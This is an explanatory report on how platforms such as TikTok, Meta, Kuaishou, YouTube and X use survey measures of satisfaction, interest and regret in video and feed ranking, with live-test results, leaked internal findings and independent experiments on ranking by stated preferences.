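The thresholds reflect how often the model is right. Above 0.76, about four in five of its favourable predictions are correct. Below 0.38, Meta aimed for only three in five predictions to be correct, so the rule demotes many videos for people who would have said they were likely to come back for more. The demotion is graded, which limits the harm from these errors because a video just under the threshold loses almost nothing. The boost is not graded, so a video at 0.77 gets all of it and one at 0.75 gets none.

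A fixed boost may also do little for the most habitual users. The 2 a.m. viewer opens the app every evening, so the model might score most of her candidate clips above 0.76. Those clips would all gain the same 0.2 and stay in the same order, whatever she thought of them. The rule would change only how they rank against the few clips that missed the boost.

### Meta's interest model for Facebook Reels

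In January 2026 Meta described how it ranks short videos on Facebook using the User True Interest Survey model, which predicts answers to the interest question. The company asks the question in randomly chosen viewing sessions each day, weights the answers to correct for who received the survey and who replied, and reduces the five-point scale to two classes.

The model is a lightweight layer on top of the main ranking model. It takes that model's predictions, along with some information about the user and the video, and learns which combinations go with a good match. It might learn that a long predicted watch time with almost no chance of a like suggests a poor match. The model identified 66% of the videos that viewers considered a match, compared with 45% for Meta's earlier rule of thumb.

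Meta uses the predictions at two stages. In the final ranking, they are another input to the value formula, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In retrieval, the earlier stage that gathers candidates, Meta uses the predictions to rebuild its profile of each user's interests and look for videos that match. It also trains some retrieval models to imitate the survey model's predictions.

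Retrieval matters because the final formula can only reorder the videos it receives. If a video about dripping taps is not among the few hundred candidates, users will not see it, however much weight the formula gives to predicted survey answers. Meta says the system now shows more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

### Kuaishou's alternative to a survey term

In Kuaishou's system, EASQ, Li and colleagues use survey answers to change the ranking model itself rather than adding a separate survey term to the final score. These answers are so scarce that the behavioural data would overwhelm them in ordinary training.

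EASQ therefore gives the answers parameters of their own. It uses low-rank adaptation, a technique common in language models, which leaves a large table of numbers in place and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin tables. If the original table were 1,000 by 1,000, it would hold a million numbers, while thin tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 would hold 16,000 in total. With only a few answers to train on, it is easier to fit 16,000 numbers than a million.

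Higher up in the model, one group of small networks learns to rank videos by behaviour and another learns to rank them by questionnaire answers. Both groups take the original table's output and the correction as input. Stopped gradients, which Google's model also used, prevent behavioural data from changing the correction and the questionnaire group's errors from changing the original table.

At this point the system can predict satisfaction, but its ranking doesn't yet aim for it. Kuaishou closes the gap with direct preference optimization, a method that developers use to train chatbots on pairs of replies when people have preferred one to the other. Here each pair consists of a video with a better questionnaire answer and one with a worse answer:

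Loss = −log σ(β × [log(m⁺/m⁻) − log(s⁺/s⁻)])

m⁺ and m⁻ are the main model's scores for the better and worse video, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the survey network's scores. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, unrelated to Meta's, which Kuaishou fixes at 0.1. Training changes the main model so as to reduce the loss.

For example, the main model might score both videos 0.6 while the survey network scores them 0.8 and 0.4, which gives a loss of about 0.73. If the main model moves to 0.75 for the better video and 0.25 for the worse one, the loss falls to about 0.67. Training therefore pushes the main model to score the more satisfying video higher, and the push is slightly stronger when the gap between the survey network's scores is larger than the gap between the main model's. Chatbot developers normally use a frozen copy of the original model in place of the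 survey network. Kuaishou continues to train its survey network on new answers, so the comparison stays current.

Once training is done, only the main model's score decides what people see, which makes the influence of the answers harder to inspect. An engineer at TikTok could set a survey weight to zero and list the videos whose ranking changed, but nobody can tell from EASQ how many seconds of watching count as much as a "satisfied" answer. In offline tests, removing the correction, the multiple networks or the preference loss made the results worse, and removing the correction had the largest effect.

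### Results of the live tests

All three companies have published results from live A/B tests.

| System | Size | Length | Survey answers | Engagement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's survey terms | Not stated | Not stated | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Dislikes −2.57%; watch time not stated | No figure |
| Meta's return question | Not stated | 14 days | Not stated | Like rate +0.17%, skip rate −0.19% | Sessions +0.03% |
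| Meta's interest model | Over 10 million users | Not stated | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% | Higher, no figure |
| EASQ, in two parts of the app | 5.1% of traffic | 7 days | Satisfied +0.9% and +0.5%; dissatisfied −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% | +0.04% in both |

In the return-question test, "not interested" feedback also fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. Bakhshi and colleagues describe their changes as percentage points in the text but label the results column with a percent sign. They probably mean percent, because sessions per user is a count and cannot rise by a percentage point.

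With a rise of 0.03%, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about eleven months. Given the margin of error, the rise could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.056%, so the test barely rules out no effect. The falls in complaints are much larger and more certain, which suggests that the rule worked mainly by removing videos that people disliked. The test does not show whether people became more likely to say they would return, because its published outcomes include no survey answers.

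The gain in engagement from Meta's interest model was about ten times Kuaishou's gain in watch time, but the two may not be comparable. Meta doesn't define "total user engagement", and if it counts actions such as shares, it could rise more than watch time does. In Kuaishou's test, people forwarded about 2% more videos but watched for only 0.5% longer. Meta may also have gained more by changing which videos reached the final ranking.

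Kuaishou's survey results also need some care because people who swipe away early never see the question. A ranking that keeps more people watching therefore also changes who gets surveyed. If the added respondents are lukewarm viewers who would otherwise have swiped away, the true improvement could be larger than reported. It could also be smaller if satisfied people became more willing to answer.

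### Why engagement rose every time

Engagement rose in every test that reported it. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that this kind of ranking can resolve long-standing trade-offs between growth and responsibility. Yu and colleagues say that the share of favourable survey answers at TikTok correlates strongly with the number of daily users.

Satisfaction and engagement might rise together because a value function scores videos one at a time. A video with a misleading title may hold someone for a minute and then prompt her to close the app in annoyance. Expected dwell time counts that minute but not the videos she would have watched next. If she would have tapped "dissatisfied", a term for predicted survey answers could demote the video and lengthen her session.

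In these tests, adding survey predictions to the ranking formulas increased engagement, so the old formulas had not been producing as much engagement as possible. The surveys gave companies a better way to pursue engagement, which was already their goal.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* suggests that satisfaction usually matches engagement when watching, liking and sharing all agree, and that the two differ more when those signals conflict. Its model learns to be less certain about videos with conflicting behavioural predictions, such as one that people finish but rarely like. Across 3 million samples, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the behavioural ranking and one derived from questionnaires.

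But companies also choose which changes to launch and which results to publish, and those choices could produce the same pattern. A small survey weight changes the order only of clips with similar scores, so it reduces engagement only slightly. A large weight promotes clips that people admire but don't watch for long. The figures below are invented.

| Survey weight | Satisfied answers | Watch time |
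|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5% | +0.3% |
| 3 | +1.5% | 0% |
| 6 | +3.0% | −1.5% |

A company unwilling to lose watch time would never set the weight above 3. At a weight of 1, it could truthfully report that satisfaction and engagement had both risen, but most of the possible gain in satisfaction would require a higher weight, which would reduce watch time.

The published tests don't rule this out. None of them gives live results for a range of weights. Li and colleagues varied the strength of their preference loss, but only offline, where they measured how well the model ranked videos by questionnaire answers. Bakhshi and colleagues list only statistically significant changes, and watch time isn't among them, so it may have stayed flat or they may not have included it. Companies do sometimes launch changes that reduce engagement, but a researcher at a platform has less reason to write up a survey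 term that reduced watch time and never launched.

Both explanations can be true. The tests are good evidence that platforms can make some improvements in satisfaction without reducing engagement. They provide little evidence of how much more satisfaction a platform could get if it accepted lower engagement. A company could show this by publishing satisfied answers and watch time for each weight it tried, including the ones it rejected.

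Kuaishou's later live tests again judged ranking changes by behaviour. *Uncertainty as Remedy* and *DrEM* (2026) both refine EASQ and compare versions for seven days on about 5% of traffic. Both call their live outcomes user satisfaction metrics, but the outcomes they list are retention, viewing and actions such as follows and comments. *Uncertainty as Remedy* compared its ranking with questionnaire answers only offline. In the live test, a refinement that lengthened viewing would have counted as a success even if it left people less satisfied.

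### Regret and later effects

None of these tests included a question about whether people regretted their use or had stayed longer than they meant to. An extra 0.5% of watch time would add 54 seconds to the 2 a.m. viewer's three hours. She might be glad of a better clip or wish she had gone to sleep.

The two tests with stated lengths, and Google's longer reward-shaping experiment, were also too short to detect a reversal as slow as the one Facebook saw with fewer quality terms. Yu and colleagues report 0.01% higher retention from a long-term reversal experiment, in which a company withdraws a change from some users after launch and compares them with everyone else. But they don't say how long the experiment lasted, and it tested an improvement to the survey model's design, not the use of survey terms.

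Claims about lasting benefit have also become more modest. The 2025 preprint by Bakhshi and colleagues presented the return question as a step toward systems that serve users' "long-term interests and values", which the 2026 version changed to "stated interests and values".

A boost can have large later effects because it changes the data the ranking learns from. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of brief videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

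Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. In their account, the reminders revealed this preference, and the algorithm learned from it and served more of the same kind of content. The evidence fits this account, since the feeds of users in the group changed even after the reminders stopped.

That boost did not depend on survey predictions, but a survey boost would feed back into the ranking in the same way, because people react to the promoted videos and the engagement models train on their reactions. A viewer at 2 a.m. could truthfully say that a bedtime message from her favourite singer was satisfying, matched her interests and made her likely to return, and then stay up watching the singer's other videos.

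## What YouTube, Facebook and X did with survey measures

People at YouTube and X have said publicly that users regret some of the time they spend there. Facebook has said since 2019 that it cares about the quality of the time people spend, not the amount. Evidence of what the companies did about this comes from their announcements, internal documents that employees leaked or courts released, and, for X, published code.

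### YouTube's "valued watchtime"

When YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on a single Trending page, which few people used. By 2011 it had also found that ranking by clicks rewarded videos that disappointed viewers. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and keeps opening videos that promise footage but show someone in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to the ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, reported that retention rose in the long run.

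Watch time includes time that viewers don't value. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommendation system, wrote in 2021 that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began to measure "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos that they rate four or five stars in a survey. It also asks people why they gave a high or low rating, and uses a model to predict ratings for everyone else.

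Suppose someone watches a 10-minute tutorial, 30 minutes of sitcom clips and five minutes of a misleading video, and rates them five, three and one stars. Her watch time is 45 minutes, but only 10 minutes count as valued watchtime. If she regrets only the misleading video, 40 minutes were unregretted, so valued watchtime is a stricter standard than absence of regret. It can also miss regret about a whole session. If Goodrow had given each of his late-night videos four stars, all of that night's watch time would have counted as valued.

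A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Arab News describes an update that used a large, ongoing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. Goodrow and his colleague Jim McFadden said the goal was to prevent the bad feelings that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. Those feelings are close to regret about a session, although YouTube's remedy was still to choose better videos.

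YouTube's best-known example of waiting for a change's long-term effect did not involve a survey. In 2015 the company noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues, citing an account Goodrow gave for a book, report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months and exceeded that of a holdout group. YouTube's 2021 post mentions only the gain, which it gives as 0.5% over two and a half months. Both accounts come from the company. If they are right, a team that judged launches on three weeks of watch time would have dropped a change that increased watch time within three months. The same could happen to a change based on survey answers.

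*Recommendations*, YouTube's current public description of its system, still lists surveys alongside viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, said in 2025 that the company wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending", as Search Engine Journal reported. In an interview covered by PPC Land, he added that no signal has a constant weight, even for one person. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like more on a phone, where the button is easier to tap. Viewers also reported in surveys that they see the same recommendations too often, and his team has tested hard limits on repeats.

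These statements are good evidence that YouTube collects survey answers and acts on some of them. But YouTube says it follows no set formula, so outsiders can't look up how much a predicted rating counts relative to a minute of watching.

### Facebook's "worth your time"

Facebook first asked people what they wanted to see. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) described a panel of over a thousand people who rated their experience every day, and a wider survey in which tens of thousands answered "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" with one to five stars. People reported a better experience when the top stories were ones they were likely both to rate highly and to engage with, so Facebook began to rank stories by predictions of both. It warned publishers that encouraging lots of clicks would probably bring only a temporary gain.

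In 2019 Facebook began asking a different question, whether a post was worth the person's time. Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) that predicted answers would affect the ranking of links from May, and of photos and videos from August. Facebook also asked people to list their closest friends. It looked for patterns in the answers, such as close friends appearing in the same photos, and used them to estimate closeness for people it hadn't asked. In July 2020 it began using surveys, along with behaviour such as hiding or reporting posts, to predict what people would not want to see.

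In 2021, Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* announced tests of further survey questions, about whether posts were inspirational and which topics people wanted to see more or less of. Facebook would also ask about posts that attracted many angry reactions. Gupta argued that surveys give a fuller picture partly because people mostly answer them separately from their immediate reaction to a post. Engagement would remain one of many signals. Most of these plans were only tests, but by September Facebook had fully launched a more prominent X button for hiding posts. Facebook's 2026 model for Reels predicts how viewers would answer another question, about whether a video matches their interests.

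The announcements contain no results, but leaked documents have some. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The question doesn't mention accuracy, but people may find false stories a poor use of their time, or dislike something else common in them, such as an angry tone. The published summary of the test doesn't include its effect on engagement.

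In a 2022 analysis, Facebook used the X button and similar feedback to train a model that predicted what people would dislike. Ranking with this model raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%. Answers that a post helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and answers that a post led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. The prevalence of what the company calls viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

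This was a fairly independent check, because Facebook trained the model on which posts people hid and judged it by their survey answers. Training on hidden posts is less likely than training on survey answers to produce a model that only appears to improve those answers by exploiting quirks in how people respond. The approach worked even though people use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

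### The "bad for the world" experiment

The best-documented conflict between a survey measure and use of the product involved a Facebook survey that asked about the world instead of the user. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, described a series of experiments that employees called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability.

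Facebook asked some users to judge posts from their feeds as "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be judged bad. An internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues found that this was especially true of the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach. According to another internal document, the question was meant to support models for demoting posts.

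The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts. They also opened Facebook less often, and executives closely monitor this measure, which the company calls sessions. According to a summary on Facebook's internal network that the reporters reviewed, the results were good except for the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach".

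Facebook approved the second version, in which the model demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds and did not reduce sessions or time spent.

Demoting more posts can still leave the worst ones with more views if the demotion is weaker. Suppose the 20 worst posts would normally get 100 views each. Demoting only those posts and cutting their views by 80% leaves 400 views. Demoting 60 posts, including those 20, but cutting views by only 20% leaves the same 20 posts with 1,600 views. The survey, the model and users' opinions could be the same in both cases. Facebook chose a demotion strength at which sessions did not fall.

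Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no News Feed change "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". Time spent could still be one reason among several, and the internal summary was about sessions rather than time spent. Osborne also said that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no decision-making authority. This is a fair objection to their account of executives' motives, but not to the written summary, in which the team itself gave the fall in sessions as its reason for trying something else.

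In this case, the survey measure gave Facebook a goal other than retention. The stronger demotion reduced sessions, which are a measure of retention. If surveys were only a better way to pursue retention, sessions should have risen or at least held steady. Facebook pursued that other goal only as far as it could without reducing retention.

Two things weaken that conclusion. First, sessions might have recovered if Facebook had kept the stronger version. The reporting doesn't say how long the early tests lasted, and other changes that reduced low-quality content had worse results at first than they did later. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos took up to three months to show a benefit, and the harm from removing quality terms from Facebook's feed took even longer to appear. Second, the survey didn't ask people about their own satisfaction. Someone can enjoy a nasty rumour about a politician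 while believing that it is bad for the world, so the experiment does not show that a more satisfying feed would bring people back less often.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Instagram built its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey because Meta's existing tracking survey, TRIPS, focused on content that broke Meta's rules. Employees also had complaints, interviews and app-store reviews, but had collected them in ways that made them hard to compare. Asking a random sample the same questions every six months would let them track progress. In the first round, in June and July 2021, Instagram also asked people who reported a bad experience follow-up questions, such as where it happened, how often, how long the feeling lasted and whether they had felt supported by Instagram.

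The results gave product teams fairly specific information. Instagram's researchers presented them in slides that later became a court exhibit. Of the unwanted sexual advances that respondents reported receiving in the past week, 68.6% happened in direct messages and 93.8% came from strangers. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. More boys than girls in that age group had been bullied (14.4% against 8.6%). Those two figures are much more consistent with an overall bullying rate of about 12% for the age group than with the 21.8% in Arturo Béjar's email to Mark Zuckerberg. Age is known only for the roughly two-thirds of respondents who finished the survey.

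Bad experiences also affected how people used Instagram. The most common response was to block or mute an account, followed by closing Instagram. Contact from a fake account discouraged posting less than any other issue, but 22.6% still said it had stopped or discouraged them from posting at least somewhat. Instagram therefore had both a business and an ethical reason to reduce such experiences.

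The slides show that the researcher planned to brief teams in small meetings and launch a second survey in December 2021. Both plans use surveys to set priorities and judge progress, not to rank posts.

More of the results became public in February 2026, when a filing in a California case brought by hundreds of families disclosed survey data that the company had kept confidential and parts of a deposition by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, according to Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026). Claims Journal reports that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images that they didn't want to see. Tech Digest adds that about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Mosseri testified that the company does not "in general" share survey results.

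This survey is very probably BEEF, since the year and the wording of the nudity question both match, though press reports don't use that name. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the nudity figure came from what users reported and not from a review of posts. That is true of any survey of experience, and a review of posts could not establish whether a teenager had wanted to see them.

Instagram's response to the nudity result is less clear. It began automatically blurring explicit images in teenagers' direct messages in September 2024, three years after the survey and about six years after executives had discussed the problem by email. The survey may have hastened the feature or had no effect on it. The survey question covered nudity anywhere on Instagram, so a filter in messages would address only part of what teenagers reported.

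Another internal document, from 2021, reports how many people used the option to hide like counts, which had slightly reduced negative social comparison in an earlier test. Cunningham and colleagues quote it from a Massachusetts lawsuit. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Meta could therefore offer a change that its surveys supported and still affect almost nobody by leaving it off by default.

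In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks its platforms pose to children and ordered it to pay $375 million. Meta said it would appeal (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). Jurors reviewed internal reports on child safety and considered specific public statements by Zuckerberg and Mosseri (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A company that surveys users about bad experiences creates a record of what its leaders could have known when they made such statements. This could make executives take the results more seriously, or make them less willing to run such surveys.

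### X and "unregretted user-seconds"

Of the major platforms, X has the stated goal most closely tied to regret. After Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, he said that it wanted to optimize for "unregretted true human user minutes". Gizmodo reports that he also polled users on how their feed compared with six months earlier. The published results were 49.5% better, 15.9% the same and 38.2% worse, which add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is wrong. The poll was also a poor test of regret, because Musk told voters that the company was trying to make the feed "as compelling as possible", and the people who vote in his polls, like Mozilla's volunteers, are not a random sample.

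Musk's later statements alternated between unregretted time and total time. In October 2023 he said that the algorithm tries to optimize time spent, so links to other sites get less attention (Axios, *Musk says X discourages links in posts*, 2023). In January 2024 he celebrated growth with a graph of total user-seconds, which had a seven-day average of 360.7 billion (Robison, *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*, 2024). A year later, in posts quoted by Social Media Today, he said that the goal was to maximize "unregretted user-seconds" and that negative posts were increasing total user time but not unregretted time.

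That distinction is sound, because total time can rise while unregretted time falls. Suppose people regretted a fifth of the 360.7 billion seconds, leaving 288.6 billion unregretted. If total time then rose by 10% but the regretted share rose to 30%, unregretted time would fall to 277.7 billion, and X would be further from its goal despite the growth in total user-seconds. To detect this, X would have to ask a sample of users which time they regretted, or find some behaviour that reliably indicates regret.

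The published code contains no sign of such a survey. X describes the final score of a post as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The weights, missing from the documentation earlier in 2026, came out with a much larger release in August, as Slashdot noted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about that release, counts about sixty predictions, which include likes, replies, shares and seconds of viewing. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the December 2026 code, gives these weights among others:

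| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Click | 0.274 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Reply between people who follow each other | 20 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Of the signals X weights, "not interested" comes closest to regret. By these weights, a 50% chance of a like adds 0.354 points to a post's score. A 0.5% chance of "not interested" subtracts 0.279, which leaves the score slightly positive, while a 0.7% chance subtracts 0.390, which makes it negative. X raised the penalty from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in December. X may see this as its way of reducing regretted time, but that is an inference from the numbers.

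The penalty for negative feedback was already high in the code that Twitter released in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the penalty because it lets people improve their feeds by saying what they don't want. But negative feedback is a weak measure of regret, because few people use such controls, and they use them on posts that annoy them. A viewer who regrets watching until 2 a.m. but liked the clips would have no reason to press "not interested" on any of them.

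X could still measure unregretted time privately and use it as a company goal without including it in the ranking formula, but its public plans concern behaviour. In October 2026 Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long article is better evidence of interest than a quick like, but people also finish things they later wish they had skipped.

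Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which average time on X in the United States rose by almost 40%. Most of the increase came while the number of active users was stable. Time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok hardly changed. The analyst could not explain the rise by the football World Cup, geopolitical tension or the US elections alone, and did not rule out a problem with the data. If the rise is real, nobody outside X can tell how much of the extra time people regret, and Musk has published nothing to suggest that X can measure it.

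The same article offers some indirect evidence from a study of 715 American users. In autumn 2024, the accounts people followed generally posted things that fitted their stated values, while the recommendation algorithm more often promoted posts that conflicted with them. The posts people replied to also tended to conflict with their values. Replies have long had a large weight in the ranking, and NYU CSMaP, a research centre, interpreted the 2023 code as valuing one reply the same as 27 retweets. A ranking that rewards replies will therefore tend to promote posts people disagree with, though some people may be glad to see and answer them.

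### Who had the final say

YouTube's executives have been open about overriding viewers' reported satisfaction. Someone may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company still won't want to recommend it. Outside evaluators judge how accurate and potentially harmful such videos are, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching ones recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Goodrow told an audience in 2021 that satisfaction is the most important thing "after responsibility" (Tubefilter, 2021).

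By YouTube's account, it lost little by this decision. In its surveys, only a very small share of viewers were satisfied with borderline videos, and many advertisers avoided such videos. The company was overriding a minority's answers, and it had commercial reasons to do so. It has given no example of keeping a change that viewers rated highly but that permanently reduced watch time.

Facebook's internal summary of the "bad for the world" tests does not name any executive who rejected the stronger demotion. The team changed its own design after the number of sessions fell. Employees who know which metric their executives watch may protect it without being told to, and when they do, there is little record of who made the decision.

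Days after the 2020 US election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal quality scores for news publishers, according to Roose and colleagues. The change made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the change had always been temporary. Two people told the reporters that policy executives had also blocked or restricted tools against false news and hateful comments because the tools would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied that political concerns or lower usage had led Facebook to shelve them.

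In 2021 Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. It still used engagement to rank the rest of the feed, so a post about cooking or football could rise because people were likely to comment on it.

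## Independent experiments on ranking by what users say they want

Outsiders learn about a company's ranking tests only if the company publishes them or somebody leaks them. Some researchers have therefore run their own tests on paid participants, often with a browser extension that copies a participant's feed or reorders it before they see it. These researchers can try rankings that no platform would launch and report results that a company might not publish.

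### Twitter feeds rebuilt from users' answers

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared several feeds for the same 806 American Twitter users. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it ("yes", "indifferent" or "no").

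The researchers used these answers to build a third feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. A fourth feed used the same answers but broke ties against tweets that were hostile to their author's political opponents. Nobody scrolled through these two feeds, so the figures for them are averages of ratings that people had already given.

| Average | Newest first | Twitter's algorithm | Users' answers | Users' answers, ties broken against hostility |
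|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Anger felt by readers (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Happiness felt by readers (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Tweets hostile to opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Wanted by the reader (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Compared with the newest-first feed, Twitter's algorithm showed tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to opponents, by 0.24. Choosing tweets by what users said they wanted removed about three-quarters of each increase.

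In the last row, satisfaction is 1.1 standard deviations higher than with the newest-first feed, but it was bound to be higher because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers. The comparison between the first two columns is more informative. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with its algorithm than with a newest-first feed, yet participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more. They wanted its political tweets less, with 22% unwanted, compared with 16% in the newest-first feed.

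Rebuilding the feed from users' answers had the side effect of showing them fewer tweets by their political opponents. Milli and colleagues found that, for both parties combined, this accounted for almost all of the drop in partisan tweets. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. For example, a Democrat who says yes to tweets mocking Republicans and no to tweets mocking Democrats would get a less hostile feed overall, but only because it leaves out her opponents' attacks. Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, had doubled the right-leaning share of the political tweets shown to left-leaning users, from 8% to 16%.

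The fourth feed largely avoided the problem. With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, so the researchers could choose the less hostile ones without giving people tweets they wanted less. A platform could also choose the less hostile of two posts when their survey predictions are too close to separate them. But it would have to decide for itself that hostility is bad, because the users' answers did not settle that.

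Some kinds of engagement come closer than others to what people say they value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users that Spider's Web reported, also compared people's stated values with the values expressed in posts they reposted or replied to. For reposts, the correlation was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans; for replies, it was −0.07 and 0.06. X could therefore bring its feed closer to users' stated values by giving replies less weight, without surveying anyone. The evidence is thin, because it rests on 961 actions by 149 people, and few of those actions were replies.

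Other researchers have ranked feeds directly by people's general values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw pairs of feeds and picked the one that contained more of a given value. This tests whether people notice the difference between the feeds, which they could do without liking the one they picked.

### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a measure closer to endorsement. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained a separate model for each question to predict a person's answer from their reactions to other articles.

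In the main experiment, 6,488 new people each reacted to 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get a recommendation from the "actual" model, one from the "ideal" model, or one picked at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. For example, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal.

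| Outcome | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received ideal recommendations also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service, though the price was hypothetical. They more often felt that the company had their best interests at heart.

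This experiment is less circular than the rebuilt Twitter feed, because the researchers trained the models on one group's wishes and judged them by another group's reactions to different questions. It also shows that the choice of question matters, since a platform would have preferred the actual model if it asked "Did you enjoy this?" and the ideal model if it asked "Was your time well spent?" Guilt about reading gossip could explain some of the second result.

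The choice to read also differed from a click in a feed. People who turned down the recommendation were told they would get a random article instead, but everyone then had to read the recommended one. This let Khambatta and colleagues compare reactions without the results being skewed by who had chosen to read. The benefits were similar for people who had wanted the article and people who hadn't.

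On a real platform, people who ignore an article get nothing from it. Out of every 100 recommended articles, users would read 52 with the actual model and 40 with the ideal one, so each article read with the ideal model would have to benefit its reader 30% more to do as much good in total. A seven-point scale can't show whether it did, because a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much benefit as a score of 2. The same problem appears in Anwar and colleagues' model of temptation, where the most enriching recommendation fails if the user picks something else.

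### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test on live feeds did not rank by users' wishes, but it did measure how people's use and experiences changed when researchers replaced the platforms' ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Language models scored or selected posts for the alternative feeds:

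- **Bridging** moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Bridging, less toxic** also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations of Democrats or Republicans.
- **Diverse approval** replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties.
- **Added news** inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets.

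The main aim was to reduce affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. An index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations across the five feeds. The gap in warmth itself narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, although the margin of error just includes zero.

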